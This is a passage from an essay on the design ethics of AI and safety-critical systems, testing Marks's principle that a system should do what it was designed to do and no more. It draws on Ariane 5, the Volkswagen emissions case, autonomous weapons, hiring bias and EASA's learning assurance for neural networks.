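A more serious limitation of structural coverage is that the measures in the table record which paths the tests take through a program, but little about the values used along them. Suppose the brake looked up its stopping distances in a table, and one entry was 500 metres by mistake. Tests at other speeds could achieve full coverage without using the bad entry. MCAS gained its low-speed behaviour through new values in a table of this kind. DO-178C now has separate rules for data files that developers can change independently of the program, including a check that such a file contains no unintended element. That check is feasible for a small table but not for a neural network,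 whose behaviour is determined almost entirely by its numbers. Dmitriev and colleagues report that a single random input can produce full code coverage of a neural network.

### The parallel rules in computer security

Security engineers arrived at similar rules for a different reason. A safety engineer can sometimes accept an extra function because it would do harm only in a very unlikely situation, but an intruder will look for that situation and try to bring it about.

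The classic rule is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and every user should have only the privileges they need to do their job. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. For example, a program that detects pedestrians doesn't need the car's mobile connection. If the designer denies it access, the program can't send pictures to anyone, even if it contains a hidden function to do so.

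Least functionality limits which functions a system offers. Under control CM-7 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, organisations must configure a system to provide only the capabilities essential to its mission. They must also prohibit or restrict functions, network ports, software and services they identify as unnecessary. An office printer that never receives faxes should have its fax service switched off, even if the service has no known faults.

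Least functionality is close to the strong reading, with the useful difference that it judges a function by whether the mission needs it, not by whether an old specification lists it. However, the organisation decides what is essential and can define it too broadly. Least privilege works even for extra functions that nobody has discovered, because it limits what they can reach. But it doesn't help when a component can cause harm using only the privileges it needs. The brake must be able to stop the car, so limiting its privileges won't prevent it from stopping for a steel plate.

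### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after main engine ignition began. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to a function that had no purpose after lift-off.

Before launch, a rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its attitude and movement, has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, assumes that the rocket is standing still. On the older Ariane 4, engineers let alignment continue for about 40 seconds into the flight. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a fresh alignment. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need it, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The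 board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value in the alignment software related to that velocity grew far larger than the programmers had expected. The software failed to convert it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't exceed 32,767. The specification required the unit running the software to respond to any such error by reporting a failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor, and it did so. The back-up unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

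Structural coverage would probably not have found this fault, because the conversion had run without trouble on Ariane 4 flights and failed only on the larger number that Ariane 5 produced. Tracing would have had a better chance if a reviewer had asked which Ariane 5 requirement called for alignment in flight.

Switching the function off after lift-off would have prevented the accident even if nobody had foreseen the overflow. The board made this its first recommendation, along with the more general rule that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". The objection to changing proven software has some merit, because changes do introduce errors. But the software's record came from a slower rocket on a different trajectory, so it was weaker evidence than it seemed.

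Protecting the conversion would also have prevented this failure. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, because the computer had a workload target of 80 per cent and they believed the remaining values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Their argument relied on the weak reading, and partners at several contractual levels agreed to it. It held for Ariane 4, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data. The source code didn't state the justification, so outside reviewers had little chance to challenge it.

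Re-specifying the unit for Ariane 5 would have addressed more of the problem. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the failure. The shutdown rule was equally unsuitable. It came from a habit of planning for random hardware faults, which a spare unit can handle, but a spare running the same software contains the same mistake. The board wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates and errors to be confined to the task in which they occur. Confining errors resembles least privilege, since a fault in alignment should never have been able to stop the whole unit.

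The engineers had a duty to remove the function, because nobody needed it in flight and they could have switched it off. But their more basic duty was to re-specify it by writing down what Ariane 5 needed and how it would fly. That would have given them good reason to drop the function and a way to discover that the number could overflow. Overflow protection matters most for functions that have to stay. It was a poor substitute here, because it depended on guessing correctly which values could overflow.

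The board accepts that the unit's supplier was following the specification it had received when it implemented the shutdown rule, but that doesn't excuse the supplier for not disclosing the limits of its own design. The unit's specification didn't state the restrictions that came from how it was built. The board thought that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, because someone could then have compared them with Ariane 5's trajectory before the launch.

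## How design ethics differs from general AI ethics

A product can do what its buyers need, with no dangerous extras, and still be wrong to use or even to build. Even if a camera system counted people at a demonstration perfectly, people would still argue over whether the police should have it. Marks assigns that argument to end-user ethics, while most writers on AI treat it as part of a much larger subject.

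The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* lists the main concerns about AI as a tool: privacy, manipulation, bias, employment, human-robot interaction, the effects of autonomy, and opacity (the difficulty of finding out how a system reached its output). In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission turned such concerns into a list of seven requirements. An AI system should be fair, transparent and technically robust, protect privacy and handle data properly, stay under human oversight and contribute to people's well-being, and somebody must be accountable for it. The encyclopedia's more recently revised entry, *Philosophy of Technology*, gives more space to how software influences people, for example through a "dark pattern", a screen layout that steers users into a subscription they didn't want.

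Some writers start earlier, by asking whether to build a product at all. *Ethical by Design*, by the Australian ethicists Beard and Longstaff, opens with the principle of "ought before can", under which designers should ask why anyone would want a product before they ask whether it is possible. Industry documents tend to skip this step. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, studied seven public statements on ethical AI, including those of OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, and found little sense in them that anyone could limit the technology. They suggest that AI companies' involvement may be the reason.

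Design ethics overlaps with general AI ethics. The European list includes "technical robustness", and Beard and Longstaff's last principle treats a design as a promise to solve the user's problem, which is close to what Marks asks for. Marks treats this part of AI ethics separately, with its own question, responsible people and kind of evidence.

| | Design ethics | General AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
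| Question | Does the system do what it was designed to do and no more? | Is the system fair, open to scrutiny and respectful of privacy, and should anyone build or use it? |
| Who answers | Programmers and testers | Makers, buyers, users, regulators and legislators |
| Evidence | Tests, reliability figures and knowledge of the field | All of that, plus the experience of affected people and arguments about rights and interests |

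According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a problem belongs to AI ethics only if we don't readily know what the right thing to do is. By that test, much of design ethics falls outside AI ethics. For example, nobody disputes that an emergency braking system should stop a car for a pedestrian, and the difficulty is in making it do so.

But some design decisions raise both kinds of problem. Suppose engineers can set the brake's detector to be cautious or sensitive. Compared with the cautious setting, the sensitive one saves 30 pedestrians a year across all cars that use it, but its false stops kill 10 people in rear-end collisions. Tests can estimate both figures, but they can't establish whether it is right to accept 10 deaths among people who would otherwise have been safe. Most people would probably choose the sensitive setting, but that is a judgement about how to distribute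 risk. An engineer makes the same judgement whenever she sets the detector, even if she thinks of it as calibration.

### Marks's argument

Marks doesn't number his steps. His 2020 article for Mind Matters supports roughly this reconstruction:

1. People can judge how well a system performs without judging how anyone uses it.
2. Its designers answer for its performance.
3. Its users, and society at large, answer for its use.
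4. So engineers can set ideology and politics aside when they apply design ethics.

In the later interview on Mind Matters, he calls design ethics "pretty well agnostic". He would let any faction help set design standards, provided it confines itself to the quality of the product. For him, whether armies should use autonomous weapons is a political and perhaps moral question to argue about outside the laboratory.

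He also concedes that "end-user concerns can drive design specifications", which weakens his position more than he seems to realize. If an army decides on moral grounds that a weapon must wait for a person's approval before firing, then a weapon that fires without approval is a failed design. The moral concern has become part of the standard before testing begins. Engineers can perhaps leave politics out when they check a product against an agreed standard, but setting that standard had to involve politics.

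### The land mine

An anti-personnel mine is about as simple as an autonomous weapon can be. It explodes when something presses on its plate. An engineer can test it thoroughly and predict what it will do. Yet more than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty that bans such mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours, including Finland and Poland, have recently withdrawn because they fear an invasion.

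This seems to support Marks's first premise. The Finnish government and the campaigners who want it back in the treaty agree on how a mine works but disagree about whether its military value justifies what it does to people. Better engineering of the fuse wouldn't end the argument, because a mine that fails to explode is, if anything, less objectionable than one that works.

However, the treaty's wording supports the other side. It covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A mine that a soldier sets off by remote control, after checking who is there, falls outside this definition. Member states promise not to develop, produce or use the banned kind. The negotiators started from what mines were doing to civilians, traced the harm to one feature of the design, and told engineers not to build it.

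Whether the mine performs well also depends on whose needs set the standard. A general may want a field closed to enemy soldiers until the war ends, but the mine closes it to everyone for decades. The mine passes if only the general's needs count, but it fails if we also count those of a farmer who returns after the war, when nobody needs it to kill anymore. Engineers can reduce this problem with a mine that deactivates itself after a few weeks, but no pressure plate can distinguish a soldier from a child.

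So the first premise is true in a limited way. Once people have set the standard, a tester can measure the mine against it without taking a position on the war. But setting the standard means deciding whose deaths count against the product, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without taking a position.

### Two cases of bias

In the Mind Matters article, Marks applies his distinction to bias. If data show that an employer's past hiring was discriminatory, "that's what the AI should announce", and he considers the design sound. The user's job is to interpret the finding and change future hiring. But he calls the Google system that labelled pictures of black people as gorillas a failed design, even though both systems learned from data and produced results that people found offensive.

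They differ in principle because the label was false, whereas a report that a company favoured men may be true. An analyst who altered the report to make it less offensive would hide the discrimination from the people who could stop it. Marks is therefore right if the product is a tool for auditing past decisions.

Most hiring software, though, ranks applicants rather than auditing past decisions, and for that job the same output can be a failure. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, with the same spread of ability, and managers hire 40 men and 20 women. Engineers then train a model to predict the managers' decisions, and it accurately reproduces the split. The employer later uses the model to fill 60 places from a similar pool. The 60 ablest applicants are 30 men and 30 women, but the model picks 40 men and 20 women, so at least ten of the men it picks are less able than ten of the women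 it rejects.

The model was trained to predict the managers' choices, and it did, but the employer wanted able staff. The design of MCAS had the same kind of mistake, because the software responded to a sensor reading when what mattered was the aircraft's actual angle. The ranking tool is a failed design by Marks's standard, and its unfairness to women is part of that failure whether or not a law forbids it. Marks reaches the opposite conclusion only because he describes the system as announcing something.

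Facial recognition is a better case for his distinction, because a company can improve a system's performance without answering critics who object to its use. Greene and colleagues recount that companies such as Microsoft responded to evidence of poor performance on darker skin by promising to improve it. The technologist Nabil Hassein then asked whose interests a system that reliably identified black people would serve. More varied training pictures would address the complaint about errors but not Hassein's objection, which might become more pressing because the police could then track people more accurately.

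### Volkswagen

Under Marks's second premise, designers are responsible for how their systems perform. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In *Self-Driving Cars*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) class this as intentional tampering, distinct from the accidents that complex systems produce.

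Volkswagen's software did exactly what its designers meant it to do, so it would count as sound design if "designed to do" referred to their intention. The cars fail only if the desired behaviour includes obeying the law and protecting people who breathe the exhaust. Marks could correctly add that Volkswagen broke its promise to customers by not delivering the clean car it advertised. But that makes the software's purpose part of the case against it, and an agnostic engineer isn't supposed to consider purposes. Elsewhere Marks accepts that purposes matter: "If the programmer is evil, the AI will perform evil tasks."

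In 2017, an American court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who had helped develop software that cheated emissions tests, to 40 months in prison. The court held him responsible for more than the software's performance, and the fact that his company wanted the software did not excuse him.

The case is harder if a manufacturer openly sells the same engine in a country with no limit on nitrogen oxides. Nobody is deceived and no law forbids it, but people who live beside busy roads still become ill. Marks's principle leaves open whether their needs count towards the desired behaviour. If they do, the engineer owes them something that neither the customer nor the state has asked for; otherwise, the engine passes his test. The engineering codes include a duty to public health, which supports counting those needs.

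Philosophers had a similar dispute over the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose rear fuel tank was dangerously exposed in collisions. According to Borenstein and colleagues, Richard De George held that engineers must meet the safety standards of their time and that customers are entitled to know how safe a car is. But he didn't think engineers generally had to challenge their managers, and he gave regulators the main responsibility for correcting such faults. Borenstein and colleagues reply that people died in the Pinto even though it met the standards of its time.

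Borenstein and colleagues prefer rules for computing that one of them, Keith Miller, helped to write. Under the first rule, those who design, develop or deploy a computing product are morally responsible for its foreseeable effects, and they share this responsibility with anyone who knowingly uses it as part of a larger system. They admit that people will dispute what a designer of self-driving cars could have foreseen. Even so, the rule corrects Marks, who writes as if responsibility passed from designer to user on delivery. Two people can both be fully to blame for one death, so a reckless driver's guilt doesn't reduce that of the engineer who could have predicted the recklessness and done something about it.

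### HARPY

Marks's third premise is that the commander who launches HARPY, a radar-hunting missile, is responsible for what it destroys. This is correct but incomplete. The commander decides to attack and chooses the time and area. Nobody should blame the missile's engineers for a government's decision to start an unjust war.

But after launch, the missile responds to whatever radar illuminates it, and the commander doesn't choose which one. It may be a military radar that the enemy has parked beside a hospital, or one that guides civilian aircraft. What happens then depends on how the designers wrote the rule for recognising a target, and on whether they gave the crew a way to call off the attack. A person firing a rifle makes these decisions themselves, whereas the designers of an autonomous weapon have made some of them years earlier, without seeing the battlefield.

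Marks more or less says this when he discusses the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. He writes that the programmer is responsible for the outcome if an autonomous AI controls the lever. By the same reasoning, HARPY's programmers are partly responsible for how it is used. His third premise therefore fails for the kind of weapon he wanted it to cover, unless the designers leave the important choices to the commander.

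Marks recommends human supervision whenever possible, and points to the US Navy's Aegis system, which crews can run at several levels of human control. He allows full autonomy when an enemy jams communications or an attack is too fast for people to follow. This is sensible design advice, but it comes at least partly from concern about who should decide to kill.

### Whether technology is neutral

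Marks's position rests on an old idea about tools that philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis. He writes that technology in general is neither good nor bad. A toaster, for example, can make toast or electrocute someone in the bath. Most philosophers reject the thesis, though Joseph Pitt is well known among them as its leading defender.

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument that objects contain no values, or contain them only trivially. Pitt reasons that if an object contains values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify them by examining it, and they can't. He imagines someone pointing to the height of a bridge on a drawing and calling it a value. The drawing has many other numbers, such as the depth of the road, and Pitt sees no principled reason to treat one of them as a moral commitment and the rest as dimensions.

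In a famous 1980 article, Langdon Winner claimed that the New York planner Robert Moses had built unusually low bridges over the roads to the Long Island beaches so that buses couldn't pass under them. This kept away the many black residents who relied on buses, Winner argued. Historians dispute the story, and it is poor evidence about Moses, but it still shows how a design could exclude people. A low bridge stops buses whatever their drivers intend, and it continues to do so long after its planner has died.

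Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes offer a less disputed example, the sea dike. Its function is to protect land from flooding, which is difficult to separate from the value of safety. A knife's function, by contrast, is to cut, which people can do for good or bad ends. Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that an object can embody a value if its function is tied closely enough to that value.

This comparison suggests that the tools in Marks's cases differ in how far their design settles their use. A toaster is close to the knife, whose design leaves its use largely open. HARPY and the land mine are much closer to the dike, whose design largely settles its use, since nearly everything HARPY can do is destroy a radar installation. Marks chose an example from the end of this range where his view is most plausible.

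Under Miller's test, an object embodies a value if a value-laden function needs certain physical features and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. His examples include city benches divided by high bars, which prevent homeless people from sleeping on them. Volkswagen's test-recognising software would easily qualify. The benches are less clear, because a council can say that the bars are armrests for people who have trouble standing up. The phrase "no other reasonable justification" is broad enough to allow many replies of this kind.

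This dispute may not need to be settled, because the neutrality thesis is about objects and Marks's argument is about what people are responsible for. Even if Pitt is right that the bridge contains no values, a planner who chose its height to exclude people did something wrong. A tester can also find out whether the dike will hold back the sea without having an opinion on coastal policy, even if Pitt's critics are right about the dike.

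The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more modest claim that is a stronger objection to Marks's argument. Technologies make some uses easier, and therefore more frequent, so responsible use has to go together with responsible design. EEJournal (2016), a trade magazine for electronics engineers, reaches a similar conclusion from a starting point close to his. It treats the user as usually the final judge of a technology's ethics, but adds that technology amplifies the user's choices, so engineers should consider whether the world can handle what they are about to create.

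### Separatism

In engineering ethics, separatism is the view that engineers supply the technique while other people supply the values. Aerostudents' *Ethics Summary*, a set of student notes, explains it through a "tripartite model". In this model, engineers answer only for their technical choices and owe duties to employers, customers and colleagues, while managers make the decisions and carry the responsibility towards society.

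One objection is that managers don't always understand a technology's effects well enough to carry that responsibility. The regulators who approved the 737 MAX had the same problem with MCAS. A second objection is that engineers can't really leave values to others. *Introduction*, an essay on activist engineering, cites research showing that engineers implicitly make political and value claims in their technical work while actively distancing themselves from such claims. Setting the brake's detector would be a small example.

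Marks is only partly a separatist. He calls the death of the pedestrian hit by Uber's car an ethical failure by programmers and testers, which a strict separatist would hesitate to do. But the engineer in his interview reports to the customer, and Marks wants "ideology and politics" kept out of design standards entirely. His position is close enough to separatism for the objections to apply.

### What can be said for Marks

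Two engineers who test the same missile should report the same accuracy, even if one supports the war and the other opposes it. Parliament needs trustworthy figures whether it wants to buy the missile or ban it, and it can't get them if testers who dislike a weapon exaggerate its faults. Engineers are also unelected, so if they secretly built their own politics into products, people on every side would have reason to complain.

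*How the Technical Sciences and the Social Sciences Should Go Hand-in-Hand*, an essay in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, argues that some "bracketing", or setting social questions aside during technical work, is necessary because it creates a system that doesn't depend on one party to make all the right decisions. The essay also accepts that bracketing does harm, and recommends that society make room for ethicists within engineering. Brumsen and Roeser (2004) describe the more general idea that people should evaluate the arrangements for making decisions about technology rather than each decision separately. On this view, an engineer who leaves the question of use to others acts well if the arrangement as a whole is sound.

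Another argument for design ethics is that broad codes of ethics don't seem to change much in practice. *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* (Hallamaa and Kalliokoski, 2022) reports a study that compared software engineers and students who had read the Association for Computing Machinery's code with others who hadn't. The study found no meaningful difference between the two groups' decisions. A narrow duty with tests attached might influence engineers more, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski want AI ethics to borrow methods from safety research. But the study they cite tested only one code, and nobody has shown that Marks's principle would do better.

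These points support a smaller claim than the one Marks makes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and engineering* distinguishes several senses of "engineering ethics", one of which works like law, with rules that bind only engineers. Design ethics makes most sense as a set of rules of this kind. An accountant must add up the figures honestly for any client, but she may refuse to work for a gangster. Similarly, an engineer can owe everyone an honest test and still refuse, on ordinary moral grounds, to work on the product.

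More than 3,000 Google employees made a decision of that sort when they protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify objects in images. Marks's distinction doesn't support his view that such protests are misguided. Under the third premise, society is responsible for how AI is used, and engineers are still members of society when they are in the laboratory.

The division of labour also depends on someone else making the decisions about use, and having the facts they need to make them. Volkswagen's engineers hid the facts from the regulator. An engineer who wants to leave those decisions to others therefore has to tell them what the product does, where it fails and who is likely to get hurt. Once she has done so, she can fairly claim to have set politics aside.

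### Official texts that combine the two

The American defence department, whose weapons Marks is defending, combines design ethics with general AI ethics. In February 2020 it adopted five principles, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To be reliable, a system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test it within those uses. To be governable, it must be designed to fulfil its intended functions and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Together these two principles are very close to Marks's sentence, but they add the ability to switch the system off. The list also commits the department to reducing unintended bias and to exercising judgement in how it uses AI, and it doesn't rank either kind of duty above the other.

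The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, goes further. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires realistic testing against adaptive opponents. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. In a missile like HARPY, such limits would return to the commander some of the choices that autonomy had moved to the designers. The third premise would then be closer to true, but only because engineers had built the missile that way for a moral reason. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before use, so the question of whether to build one comes first.

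The 2020 revision of the IEEE code puts both kinds of duty in one clause. Besides the duty to the public that Marks quotes, it commits members to try to follow "ethical design" practices, to protect privacy, and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. Marks leaves out the duty to disclose, which his division of labour needs most. The clause is still vague about particular products, and Borenstein and colleagues note that it can be unclear how to apply such a duty when professionals disagree.

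In early 2026, an AI supplier and a military customer disagreed about where design ends and use begins. The US defence department, which was using Anthropic's model Claude, wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of people in the United States. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

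Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each refusal. On weapons, he argued mainly that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. This is an argument from design ethics, and the kind of warning that the Ariane 5 inquiry wanted from suppliers. It would no longer hold if the models became reliable enough, which tests could in principle show. On surveillance, he argued that it was incompatible with democratic values. A more capable model would make that problem worse, and testing couldn't resolve it.

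The department held that the law and its own policies already governed its conduct, and that a private company shouldn't decide what the military may lawfully do. This is essentially Marks's third premise, and it has some force against the refusal on surveillance, because elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they use their tools. It has much less force against the refusal on autonomous weapons. A customer's legal right to use a product in some way doesn't make the product reliable for that use, and by Marks's own account, a supplier who doubts its reliability can't give the assurance that design ethics requires.

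## Specifying a component that learns from data

A supplier can assure a customer that a product does what it was designed to do only if someone has recorded the intended behavior and can compare the product with that record. Developers of ordinary aircraft software do much of this comparison by tracing between requirements and code. With a neural network, they can trace requirements to the network as a whole but not to its internal parts.

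*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, describes a hypothetical system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft's nose on the runway centreline after touchdown. A network takes a picture shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels and returns the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the line. The network is tiny by current standards, with about 2,290 adjustable parameters. One requirement is that it compute the angle. In hand-written software, a reviewer could ask which lines do that. In this network, all but the last 18 parameters contribute to both the angle and the distance, so asking which ones compute the angle has no useful answer.

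Testers can still check whether the angle is right, but they can't trace the component back to its requirements, which would expose extra functions. Structural coverage can't replace that trace. The loss therefore most affects the "and no more" half of Marks's principle. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the requirements themselves become harder to write, because much of the intended behaviour emerges only in training.

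### What stands in for the specification

Engineers who can't write the detailed rules still make choices that determine what the network will do:

- The training data are the examples from which it learns.
- The labels are the right answers attached to those examples, such as a box that a person has drawn around each pedestrian.
- The loss function turns the network's mistakes into a single number, and training adjusts the network to make that number smaller.
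- The performance targets set how well the finished network must do on examples it hasn't met.

Paul and colleagues treat whatever the network learns from its data as the counterpart of low-level requirements. The one low-level requirement they write for the runway network, which does not mention runways, is that the training pictures must include every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output.

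The loss function is also a design decision. The runway network's loss adds the squared errors of its two outputs. If these are in metres and degrees, as the definitions suggest, training penalises an error of one metre in position as much as an error of one degree in heading. At 30 metres per second, one degree carries the aircraft half a metre sideways every second. Whether the two errors are equally bad is a question for a pilot, but an engineer can easily settle it by accident when choosing a convenient formula.

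ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI safety, defines an AI model as something that produces inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) quote this definition and find it useful because it excludes ordinary rule-based programs, which broader definitions, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, can include.

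### A pedestrian detector, from the road to the data

Suppose a team building the detector for an emergency brake starts from what people on the road need and works down to something a network can learn from. Each step is reasonable but loses some of the original meaning.

| Level | What the team writes | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | At up to 50 km/h, the car stops before it touches a pedestrian. | People the writer didn't picture, such as someone lying in the road |
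| Detector | Report every pedestrian in the car's path between 20 and 14 metres ahead. | Anyone on the pavement who is about to step out |
| Performance target | Find 95 per cent of the pedestrians in the test pictures. | Who the other 5 per cent are |
| Training data | Collect 100,000 pictures, a third of them at night, with people of all heights. | Combinations, such as a child at night in the rain |
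| Labels | Draw a box around each pedestrian. | Whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian |
| Loss function | Minimise the average error over all boxes. | That missing a child nearby is worse than drawing a loose box round an adult far away |

The performance target probably loses the most. At 50 km/h, a camera that takes ten pictures a second gets five pictures of a pedestrian as the car closes from 20 metres to 14. The car brakes if the detector finds her in any of them. If the detector has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing her in each picture, it misses her in all five about three times in ten million. But the pictures are nearly identical, and a dark coat against a dark hedge is hard to make out in every one. In the worst case, the detector misses one pedestrian in twenty in all five pictures and always finds the rest, so it still scores 95 per cent but the car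 fails to brake for one person in twenty. The same score is therefore compatible with risks of failing to brake that differ by a factor of 160,000.

So a team needs a way to work out the risk on the road from a component's score on pictures. Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 requires this connection but doesn't specify how to make it. The document assumes that someone has analysed the vehicle's safety and written requirements for the whole system before work on the AI component begins.

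Averages can also hide failures on rare groups. If 50 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians are pushing bicycles, a detector that misses all 50 lowers its overall detection rate by only half a percentage point. The team can set a separate target for that group or give it more weight in the loss function, but only if someone thinks of it first. A written specification also depends on someone thinking of each case, but a colleague can read it in an afternoon and notice what is missing, which nobody can do with 100,000 pictures.

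### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a good dataset and a sensible target may leave open the choice among several quite different models. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

One of their illustrations is the simplest mathematical model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 a day give growth of 0.2, and so do rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But with the first pair, 30 per cent of the population is ill at the peak, and with the second only 6 per cent. A forecaster who uses whichever pair the computer happens to find first leaves the predicted peak, the most important part of the forecast, to chance.

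D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same pictures with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used to start training. On ordinary test pictures, the copies all scored about 76 per cent, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated pictures, the average fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. Some copies did noticeably better than others on the pixelated pictures, but the ordinary test scores didn't show which ones. The classifier is now old, but the same problem arises whenever models differ only on kinds of input that the test leaves out.

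The runway study gives newer figures on a related problem, from separate networks trained on morning, afternoon and overcast pictures. Their errors, measured by the loss function, were fairly close on afternoon pictures, at 4.7, 3.3 and 3.9, but on night pictures they were 103, 69 and 78. This shows that a low error by day is a poor guide to the error at night, though it isn't underspecification in the strict sense, because the networks learned from different data. A network trained on all four conditions had an error of 15.7 at night, lower than the 21.6 of a network trained on night pictures alone, so more varied data clearly helped. Even so, its error at night was four to six times its error by day, although its developers had included as many night pictures as any other kind.

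### Partial specifications

An engineer who can't define what a pedestrian looks like can still write down some things that must be true of any acceptable detector. Rules of this kind form a partial specification. For the emergency brake, they might include:

- Darkening a picture slightly must not make a pedestrian disappear from the output.
- The size of a detected person must be physically possible. With a typical camera, someone between 1 and 2.2 metres tall who stands 20 metres away fills between 50 and 110 pixels, so a box 400 pixels high is a mistake.
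- A solid object must not vanish, or lose its speed, between two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart.

These rules recover some of what engineers lost when they gave up tracing, because people can read and argue about them. Testers can also use unlabelled pictures to check the rule about darkening, since it only compares two outputs. For some small networks, engineers can prove that such a rule always holds.

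The runway system has a partial specification at the level of the aircraft. Three cameras each feed their own copy of the perception software, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. It can apply this rule without knowing the true angle. But if the three copies contain the same network, they could agree on a wrong answer, much as Ariane 5's identical back-up unit failed along with the active one.

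A partial specification can also be wrong. The rule about size would reject a toddler or a person lying in the road, so when a detection breaks the rule, it would be safer for the car to become cautious than to discard the detection. These rules also can't replace a performance target, because a detector that never reports anyone satisfies all three.

### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most developed replacement for tracing, which it calls learning assurance. EASA defines this as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The component must also meet its requirements and cope with new inputs and small disturbances.

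Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming back up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint project of EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, set out the steps:

1. Developers write the component's requirements, including the conditions in which it has to work.
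2. They collect, label and process separate sets of data for training, for comparing candidate models (validation) and for the final test.
3. Before training starts, they choose the measures of success, the kinds of model to try and the strategy for picking a winner.
4. They train the candidates, compare them on the validation data and select one, without touching the test data.
5. They evaluate the selected model on the test data, estimate how well it will do on new inputs, and pass its failures to the safety engineers.
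6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one they trained it on.
7. They check that the converted model has kept its accuracy and that it fits the available time and memory.
8. A separate check confirms that the team used the data properly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
9. Ordinary system tests compare the result with the original requirements.

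The team locks the test data away in step 4 so that it can't use that data to choose a model. Suppose twenty candidates all have a true accuracy of 95 per cent, and the team compares them on 1,000 test pictures. Luck alone will typically move each score by about 0.7 points either way, so the best of the twenty will probably score around 96.3, and a team that chose its model this way would report an improvement that doesn't exist.

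Learning assurance brings back a kind of tracing. An investigator should be able to follow a deployed model back through its training runs to the raw data, and perhaps find the batch of bad labels that caused a fault. But knowing where a model came from isn't enough to predict what it will do with the next picture.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is similarly concerned that the standard now in preparation, which shares EASA's approach, puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. It also uses "unintended behavior" to mean the model's output for inputs outside the conditions it was designed for. Under this tidy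 definition, missing a pedestrian on an ordinary street counts as an error within intended behaviour. Anyone who wants to apply "and no more" to a network therefore also has to look within the design conditions for behaviour it was not designed to have.

Developers also have to work out much of the method themselves. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) notes that EASA asks for a description of a learned component's operating conditions but prescribes no format or method for it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method that derives the description from documents about the whole system, and applies it to collision avoidance.

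### How far the rules have got

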